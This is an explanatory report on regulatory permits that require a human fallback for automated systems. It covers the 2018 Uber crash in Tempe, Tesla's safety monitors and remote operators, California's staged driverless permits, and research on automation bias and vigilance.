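# Permits that require a human fallback, and how regulators check that the human is really there

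## What a human fallback condition is and what there is to check

A company that wants to test a self-driving car on California's public roads starts with a permit that requires a person in the driver's seat. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires this test driver to supervise the car and drive it when needed. The driver must either have "situational awareness" of the car and its surroundings, or be actively monitoring the car and able to take physical control immediately. The department announced the current version of the regulations on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

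A human fallback condition requires the operator of an automated system, in return for a regulator's permission to run it, to keep a person who supervises the system, takes over from it, advises it or reviews its decisions. Similar conditions apply to some drone flights, to software that recommends diagnoses or renews prescriptions, to insurers that use algorithms to deny claims, and to the systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. The permission may be a licence, a waiver, an exemption, a type approval or an agreement not to enforce a rule. This report calls all of these "permits".

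The fallback can also be nominal, meaning that a person is assigned but lacks the attention, time, information or authority to change what the system does. A nominal fallback can produce the same certificates and signatures as a working one, so checking the condition matters as much as setting it.

### Why regulators ask for a person

Regulators require a human fallback partly because a system has to run somewhere before anyone can show that it is safe, and a person who can step in makes the trial tolerable. In California, a maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver aboard before it can apply to test without one. For heavy trucks, the figure is 500,000. The department can later order a driver back into the car. The AI Act rests on a related idea, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes as using human oversight to reduce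 the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

The other reason to require a human is responsibility. A test driver in California must obey the traffic laws whether or not the car is driving itself, so someone in the car always has a driver's duties. Separately, the manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Some writers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could do little about. RMIT Vietnam's *Living safely with AI* applies the phrase to the driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. People in that position seem to notice their lack of control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without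 a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

### Four roles

What a fallback can achieve depends on what the person does and when.

Some people watch continuously, such as the safety driver in a test car or the visual observer who scans the sky around a drone. The system may give no warning, so they have to notice the problem themselves and often have only seconds to act.

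A person who takes over on request has a different job. The car drives itself until it issues a transition demand, a signal to take the wheel within a set time. The system has to detect when it is reaching its limits, and the person has to work out what is happening fast enough to drive safely. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and stress that a safe transfer of control requires enough awareness of the situation.

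California defines a remote assistant as someone who remotely gives a vehicle information or a revised goal when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts the vehicle that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. A remote assistant does not steer or brake, and anyone who does so remotely is a remote driver, a separate category with its own permit.

Finally, a person may review a decision before or after it takes effect. A doctor who reads a software recommendation before treating a patient can stop an error before it does damage. An auditor who looks at the same recommendation a month later can correct the record or have the system changed, which mainly helps later patients. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts a person only if they can influence the decision before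 it applies and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

### Six questions

Laws that require human supervision tend not to define it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* criticizes both the AI Act and European data protection law for failing to set criteria for adequate supervision or name the competencies overseers need.

Research on oversight offers a starting point. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes over from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer. The person needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of themselves (someone exhausted or drunk fails here) and the motivation to do the job properly. Writing about healthcare, *From model failure to system harm* adds the need for "cognitive space" and a real opportunity to act. Motivation is hard for a regulator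 to observe directly, but its effects show up in attention and in results. Put as things that someone could go and check, the requirements become six questions:

1. Is the person present? They have to be in the seat, at the screen or on shift whenever the system operates.
2. Is the person qualified? This is the easiest one to write into a rule. California wants a licence held for three years, a nearly clean driving record and training that includes recovery from hazardous situations.
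3. Is the person attentive? Someone can be in the seat, with every certificate, and be looking at a phone.
4. Does the person have enough time and information? A reviewer with two hundred files and an afternoon does not, and neither does a remote assistant with a frozen video feed.
5. Does the person have authority to overrule the system, without needing permission or fearing a penalty for slowing things down?
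6. Does the person in practice change outcomes? Gaube and colleagues set a stricter standard and judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, since an override can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A case from the ICO's work on recruitment shows how a fallback can pass several of these checks and still be nominal. A hiring manager uses a tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was told in training to review every score, can read each applicant's answers, and makes the final selection. In practice the manager concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. The same manager may review the greens properly, in which case a single verdict on the whole process would be wrong for one of the two groups.

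### Ways of checking

Regulators have six main ways to find out.

- The operator's own declaration: the company states that the person exists and is competent, as California's manufacturers do when they certify each test driver.
- Reports and logs: the operator records what the person did, for example in California's monthly reports of test drivers taking over after a system failure.
- Inspection: officials examine records, premises or people at work. California keeps the working-hours logs of remote truck drivers open to this.
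- Sensors that watch the human: a camera follows the eyes and head, or the steering wheel registers hands.
- Seeded tests: someone places a known error or hazard among the real cases and sees whether the human catches it.
- Investigation after an accident: investigators reconstruct what the person saw and did. California makes manufacturers store at least the last 30 seconds of the vehicle's own sensor data before a collision.

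The declaration takes the least effort of these and is the easiest to get wrong in good faith. Most of the employers in the ICO's inquiry believed their tools merely supported human decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw indicated that the tools were making them. The inquiry covered more than 30 employers and reported on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Seeded tests take the most effort and are the hardest to get wrong in good faith. The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for organisations that use AI, includes "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, but only as an option to consider. The ICO expects, among other things, logs of overrides with reasons, manageable caseloads and suitable qualifications.

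### Automation bias

Attention is the hardest of the six questions, partly because people fail at it without meaning to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

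The classic experiment comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

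Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain these errors.

The group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the group without it. Both results matter to a regulator, but a fallback condition exists for when the machine fails, and in those cases the people with the aid did far worse. The published version is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

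Students using a joystick in the 1990s were doing quite different work from a radiologist or a claims reviewer today. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 newer experimental studies with 19,774 participants, including doctors. Trust in the system and task difficulty were the main drivers of automation bias, and workload and time pressure made it worse. Expertise gives some protection. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often do not help and can increase misplaced trust; having people verify more for themselves works better. However, three of the studies suggest that professionals mostly accept advice that fits what they already thought, which would make the problem confirmation bias more than deference to machines. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, find that existing reviews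 are fragmented and often cover only one bias or field.

A permit condition that works partly by making someone responsible assumes that responsibility will make that person check more carefully, but the evidence for this is mixed. Romeo and Conti found no empirical support for it, and cite an experiment on personnel selection in which measures to increase responsibility had no significant effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the size of automation bias. Given this disagreement, the threat of blame should not be relied on to keep a reviewer alert.

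### Declining attention

The second weakness is that people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, even without misleading advice. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. N. H. Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948. In his best-known task, people monitored a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of the pointer. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that their performance had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for any permit whose main safeguard is an instruction to pay attention. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of reactions.

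The effect is about as well established as findings in psychology get, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat its cause as an open problem after more than 75 years. Klein and Feltmate discuss three candidates: watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, may become more reluctant to report one, or may stop attending for a while. The answer would affect which checks are worth buying. A camera aimed at a safety driver's eyes can detect a glance at a phone, but it will probably miss a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, or one who sees a pedestrian but takes a second too long to judge them a hazard.

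### Why few interventions prove nothing

A human fallback who hardly ever intervenes may still be doing the job. A good system needs few interventions, and a reviewer who agrees with it nearly every time may be right nearly every time. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* notes that following a recommendation is useful when it is correct and harmful when it is wrong, so the assessment has to take the quality of the recommendation into account.

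Improving the system can also make the human a less reliable fallback. Romeo and Conti note that greater accuracy can strengthen trust and so make automation bias more likely. A person monitoring the system also gets less practice when there are fewer real events to respond to. If a safety driver took over ten times last year and once this year, the car may have improved a lot, the driver may have stopped watching, or both. Telling which requires knowing how often the car was wrong.

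## Safety drivers inside the car: Uber in Arizona, Tesla in Texas and California

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Safety driver Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, logged its sensor data and filmed its driver, so investigators could compare what the software and the human were doing in each fraction of a second.

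### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who do that. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not predict where she was heading.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
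| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the software predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle"; still no predicted collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
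| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software paused to recheck the hazard and give the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision when the pause ended, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften the impact.

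Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking active, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. With Volvo's systems off, Uber relied on Vasquez to handle almost any emergency its software misjudged.

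The safety driver would have had enough time to react if she had been watching the road. Streetlights lit the road, and in a test four days later a police officer driving the same car could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

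Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that it was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One look, on the same stretch of road a lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes.

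About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted Vasquez that automated driving was ending, and she took control three seconds later. One response proves little, but it illustrates the difference between taking over when alerted and watching continuously. Her job also covered situations in which the car gave no alert.

### A trained driver and an unwatched camera

A regulator who checked only presence and qualifications would have passed Vasquez. She had completed at least three weeks of Uber's training, which included a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for jaywalking pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience, fatigue and impairment as factors in the crash.

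When Vasquez started training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the jobs. A new tablet had made the note-taking simpler, and using one person per car let the company run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. The change also removed a second observer and, as the NTSB noted, a reminder of the operator's role.

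Having operators work alone also weakened Uber's supervision. The company encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator alone in a car had no colleague to see them, so Uber had to rely on the inward-facing camera. Managers told investigators that they spot-checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber could not document how often. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage.

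Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, even though it checked the footage only occasionally. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some of its safety drivers were using phones at the wheel, and it could have used the camera in every car to find out how many.

The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it seldom fails. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so an operator had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. The Board criticised Uber for failing to recognise and guard against this risk.

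When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car and limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and tested at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the failures in oversight. All of them were available in some form before the crash, although keeping Volvo's braking on required engineering work to fix the radar interference.

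### What Arizona required

An Arizona executive order of August 2015 let companies test automated cars with or without anyone inside, as long as someone could direct the car's movement if necessary. The order did not tell the state's transport department to ask for applications, and Uber submitted none.

A second order took effect on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required a company that wanted to test with nobody in the car to send the department a written statement that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and was registered and insured. The department had no process for verifying these statements. A company testing with a person in the car had to follow existing laws but did not have to send the department anything.

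Having a safety driver in the car exempted Uber from the only paperwork Arizona had. The exemption treated the driver as a safeguard whether or not the company had any means of keeping that person attentive. The reasoning is understandable, since a car with a human at the wheel looks much like an ordinary car. Of the six questions in the previous section, Arizona's rules addressed only the first, whether a driver was present, and nobody at the department checked even that.

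The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state did not change the rules for other companies. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, they could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

### What became of the recommendations

The Board recommended that Arizona require every company testing automated cars to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and of "operator inattentiveness", and that a group of experts evaluate the application before the state issues a permit. The Board also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, to make its voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of safety drivers. At the time, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held a California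 testing permit.

NHTSA declined in March 2020, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate this kind of information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to make progress on transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). This argument has some merit for driving software, because there was no settled test of whether a car perceives pedestrians well enough, but it is much weaker for safety drivers. Officials do not need to know how to test a car's perception to ask whether a company films its safety drivers, how much of the footage it reviews and how often it catches someone with a phone.

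Neither Arizona nor NHTSA appears to have adopted the recommendations. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a status page updated in April 2026, labels both recommendations to NHTSA "Open – Unacceptable Response" and lists both recommendations to Arizona as still awaiting a response, more than six years later.

The Board has closed the other two recommendations. In one, it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to require applications. In the other, it asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closures to December 2020 and April 2024 but doesn't give reasons for them. Another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit by then, so the second closure is weak evidence that anyone completed the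 work.

Pennsylvania came closest to what the NTSB wanted, and it acted before the report came out. State officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance they issued in July 2018. A company applying to test had to describe its measures against fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, it needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single driver. Officials asked all of the first six applicants for more documents or clarification, which suggests they were reading the applications. All six companies were using two people per car when the NTSB reported. However, the scheme was voluntary, and officials still judged companies' plans rather than how drivers behaved on the road.

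### Who took the blame

The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she did not explain why. Her decision removed the conflict, so the rest of the case went back to Maricopa County.

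Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, and in her analogy the human who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it. She argues that designers, managers and operators share control over such a system, but people still tend to hold the person at the controls responsible. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that in both cases attention focused on the operators'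 mistakes rather than on the design of the systems that had confused them.

Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person convicted in the Tempe case, although Uber's engineers had chosen the braking delay, its managers had removed the second operator and left most of the footage unwatched, and the state had asked the company for nothing.

But Elish is concerned with people who had limited control over what went wrong, and Vasquez could have stopped the car at any moment by pressing a pedal. Uber paid her mainly to watch the road. She knew about jaywalkers from her training, and phone use was grounds for dismissal. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed weak oversight by Uber and Arizona, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, as contributing factors.

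*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, but a person who was already watching had two seconds or more. Responding in that time is demanding, though within the range of ordinary driving. The article classifies the car as Level 3, in which a human takes over when the system prompts them. Uber's procedures, however, required constant watching, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. By that standard, Vasquez had stopped doing the job long before the alarm.

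The reply to Elish therefore succeeds on the phone, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole arrangement. If Vasquez had left the phone at home and been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped into the road, prosecutors would have had a much harder case, and Herzberg might still have died. The research on vigilance suggests that such lapses are normal, and a criminal penalty for the worst offenders does little to prevent them. Vasquez looked away for a third of the drive even though she already had a legal duty of care and faced the threat of dismissal.

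### Tesla's drivers in California

Tesla, which launched its ride service in 2025, has put its human fallback in a different place in each state. In California, people sit at the wheel. The service there began with human drivers using driver-assistance software, under the kind of passenger-carrier permit a limousine company needs. Legally, these people are ordinary drivers assisted by software. California's rules for test drivers, and the takeover reports its testing permits require, apply only to cars the state counts as autonomous.

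The work is still close to what Vasquez was hired to do. The software steers and brakes, and the human has to notice when it is about to make a mistake. The NTSB has found that drivers using such systems can stop paying attention to the task for long periods, and it says the United States urgently needs performance standards for the cameras that monitor them. In 2026 it recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in new cars with these systems. The Board wants the cameras to add up short glances over time and to tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in the same line of sight.

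The Tempe footage shows Vasquez looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, 16 of them for less than three seconds. A system that waits for several seconds of inattention, like the one Uber installed after the crash, could have missed most of these glances.

### Tesla's monitors in Texas

In Austin, where the service opened in June 2025, Tesla put an employee in the front passenger seat. Someone sitting there can see the road but has no steering wheel or brake pedal in front of them, so even a perfectly attentive monitor is a weaker fallback than a safety driver. The position may also make the employee's duty less clear, since they are plainly not driving.

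Texas did not require a monitor in the car. Tesla chose to provide one and could stop at any time, much as Uber had dropped its second operator without asking anyone. Tesla withdrew the monitors gradually. In August 2026, more than a year after the launch, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the fleet appeared to be running without them. Journalists were still trying to establish whether a person was in the car, the simplest of the six questions.

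From 2017, Texas allowed companies to run driverless cars without a state permit. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which since 2026 has required companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially in a car with no human driver. A company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law, have a recording device, comply with federal vehicle standards and can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The department can suspend or revoke an authorisation.

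This is a real improvement on what Texas had before, mainly because the state can now revoke a company's authorization. Like Arizona's 2018 order, it relies on the company's own declaration. The conditions also concern the car and do not require a monitor inside it, and the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

### Remote driving at up to 10 mph

Once the safety monitor leaves the car, the remaining human works remotely at a screen. In a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was questioning seven companies about their remote staff, Karen Steakley of Tesla wrote that operators in Austin and Palo Alto help when a car or a rider requests it. They can send the car guidance, alter its path, change its destination or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

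As a last resort, an operator can also take direct control of a car that is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Steakley says direct control starts only from a standstill. This control lets operators move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to collect it. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) described the service's practical problems with stranded cars in June. Tesla calls all these employees remote assistance operators, but those who take direct control are acting as remote drivers.

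The speed limits make remote driving safer, but they also show how little it can replace a safety driver in the car. A remote operator cannot connect to a car at will. Tesla's software assigns one when there is a request, so nobody is watching remotely for hazards the car has missed. Uber's software recognised the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. A similar failure in a Tesla today would leave no time for a request, and the car would be moving far too fast for an operator to take over. The software alone would have to prevent the collision, and a remote operator could help once the car had stopped.

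Tesla does screen and monitor these operators. Before they start work, they must have held a US driving licence for at least three years, pass a drug test and satisfy a team leader in simulated cases. A typical shift includes 7.5 hours of active work. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week, and its software is supposed to detect inattention. These checks are stronger on paper than Uber's were in 2018, but Uber also had a camera and a policy of spot checks, and Tesla designs the audits, carries them out and keeps the results. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that Tesla refused to disclose how often its operators intervene and gave no figures for the connection delay.

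### Cars without a steering wheel

In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car that cannot have a safety driver because it has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) noted that passengers cannot take control in an emergency. If testing turns up a problem with a conventional car, a company or a regulator can put a driver back at the wheel within a day, but a Cybercab can only be left on the road or taken out of service.

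NHTSA responded by opening a review of about 1,000 Cybercabs. According to *Musks förarlösa taxi har börjat rulla på vägarna i Texas* (Andersen, 2026), the agency wants to know how Tesla concluded that a car without a steering wheel, an accelerator pedal or mirrors meets federal safety standards. Compliance with those standards is also among the things a company must certify to get its authorisation in Texas. Tesla had still not publicly explained its reasoning when it extended the Cybercab service to Dallas in November, according to *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (The Daily Car News, 2026).

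The review concerns the car's equipment, so it may settle whether a Cybercab needs a mirror without addressing how many people should be available to help when one gets stuck, or how quickly they should respond. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the state's register listed 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, and that riders had logged 518 of them on the road. Outsiders can therefore roughly count the cars, but not the remote operators who support them. When Markey asked how many operators work at each centre, Steakley gave him only the names of the two cities.

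## California's staged permits for driverless cars

California requires far more than Texas before it allows a car on the road with nobody at the wheel. A company must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then offer a commercial service. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the first two stages. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the last, where "deployment" means running the cars on public roads outside a test programme.

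| Stage | Human fallback | Test miles needed first, light vehicles | Test miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A test driver in the driver's seat | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Testing without a driver | Remote staff who can stop the vehicle and talk to emergency services | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
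| Driverless deployment | The same remote staff | A further 50,000 without a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver |

Few companies have advanced beyond testing with a driver. In June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, six had received one to test without a driver, and three had received one for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators.

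### Testing with a safety driver

For the first permit, the company gives the department each test driver's name and licence number, and the department issues each driver an individual permit. The company also certifies the driver's record and training and submits an outline of the training course. The training must account for the driver's experience and the maturity of the software.

The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The department checks within 10 business days that the application is complete. It then reviews the substance and can bring in outside experts. The law firm Covington contrasts this review with NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, which the agency does not approve or comment on.

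This is close to the application and expert review that the NTSB wanted from Arizona after the Tempe crash. However, the department does not ask for all the evidence behind the safety case and accepts a description of how that evidence supports the company's argument. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes to the regulation, calls the evidence potentially "highly technical and voluminous".

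Qualifications are the easiest part for the department to verify, because it issues driving licences itself. According to the California State Assembly, the department took away the developer Pony.ai's permit for a time because of test drivers with safety violations.

Checking that a test driver is paying attention is much harder, and the regulation requires little that would help the department do it. Companies do not have to film their test drivers or put a second person in the car. Only test drivers in heavy trucks have a legal limit on their hours. The crash recorder that California requires covers the driving system's sensors. Uber filmed its drivers, but if a company chose not to, the department might never find out whether a driver had been watching the road.

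### Taking the driver out

The 50,000 miles required for a driverless test permit must cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours in which the system is meant to work. Makers of heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles, but up to 400,000 of those can be in other states if they report those miles as California requires. Very slow vehicles need only 10,000 miles. The company reports the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking with its application.

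These distances are short. By the Assembly's figures, Waymo averaged about 61,000 miles a day between the start of 2023 and September 2025, so its fleet could have met the light-vehicle requirement in less than a day. Fifty thousand miles of testing should expose a system that fails every few hundred miles, but it can provide very little evidence about rare, serious crashes. The department must therefore rely heavily on the safety case. Before it allows deployment, it must also give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk", which Covington notes is not defined in the regulation.

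A car without a driver must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The company certifies that the car has a link to remote staff and that the company continuously monitors the car and the link. In the safety case, the company must explain what triggers a request for help, how quickly help comes, what the remote assistant can see, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. It also sends photographs of the screens and controls.

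Those are the right questions to ask about a remote fallback, and a company that had never measured its delays would struggle to answer them. But the regulation sets no maximum delay, so the department has to judge what delay is too long.

Some deployed cars still need a person in the driver's seat. California calls this person a "fallback-ready user". They may stop watching the road but must respond when the car prompts them.

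### What the department can check about remote staff

Under the 2018 rules, companies only had to certify that each remote operator had completed training, according to Traffic Technology Today's *California DMV approves new rules for testing AVs without human drivers*. The 2026 regulation requires much more, though less than the DMV first proposed. The DMV had planned to require an individual permit for remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

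Remote drivers must meet the same licence and driving-record requirements as test drivers. Remote assistants need a valid licence and training for each type of request. The department told the Assembly's staff that a foreign licence counts, so companies can base these jobs overseas.

| Duty | What the department could check | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Its own records, for people licensed in California | The driving history of an assistant licensed abroad |
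| Training | Course outlines and the company's list of who can handle which task | How well those people perform on shift |
| Staffing | Whether the company has described how it decides how many assistants to have available | Whether that is enough, since the regulation sets no minimum |
| Answering emergency services within 30 seconds | Call records, or a test call | How quickly staff answer the car |
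| Ability to stop the car remotely | A demonstration | Whether staff would notice that the car needed stopping |
| Fatigue | Hours logs for remote truck drivers; a written risk assessment for other remote drivers | How tired an assistant is, since neither check covers assistants |

The 30-second rule, which applied to light vehicles from July 2026, is the best of these for a regulator because it is easy to tell when a company has missed the limit. An official could run a seeded test at almost no cost by ringing the line at three in the morning and timing the answer. The rule was needed because Waymo had left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

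The rule sets a deadline for responding to police officers and firefighters, but not for responding to a car waiting for advice in the middle of a junction or to a worried passenger.

The staffing duty is the weakest, because a company has to describe a process for deciding how many people it needs but could follow that process and still have too few during a power cut. The Assembly's staff also noted that California limits taxi drivers to 12 hours of driving in 24 before they must take a six-hour break, but has no equivalent limit for people who drive light vehicles remotely.

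The department can demand records after an incident, and it can suspend a company that does not respond. The regulation does not set up routine inspections of remote centres, except for the truck drivers' records. The department will probably look closely at a company's remote staff only after something has gone wrong.

### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known figures on self-driving cars in California came from disengagement reports. Each company with a testing permit counted its own disengagements and reported the number, the reasons and the miles driven to the department every year. Journalists and investors could use these reports to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement, but the ranking meant little.

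A disengagement happened when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over. What safety requires is a matter of judgement. Suppose two companies run identical cars on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the other tells them to wait until the danger is obvious. The first company will report more disengagements, even though its testing is probably safer. Companies also chose where to test, and a mile of empty suburban road is much easier to drive than a mile of central San Francisco.

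Even officials describe the old rule differently. The Assembly's paper gives the definition above, which covers failures and safety. The department's Final Statement of Reasons says companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed this broader reading would have looked much worse than one that followed the Assembly's.

The reports also covered only testing. A company with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements on its commercial trips, so the figures left out much of the driving that the public encountered.

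The department dropped the reports in 2026, partly because companies had lobbied for a narrower measure. It concluded that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Four kinds of data replace them:

- **System failures.** The company reports each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. It gives the time, place and cause in plain language.
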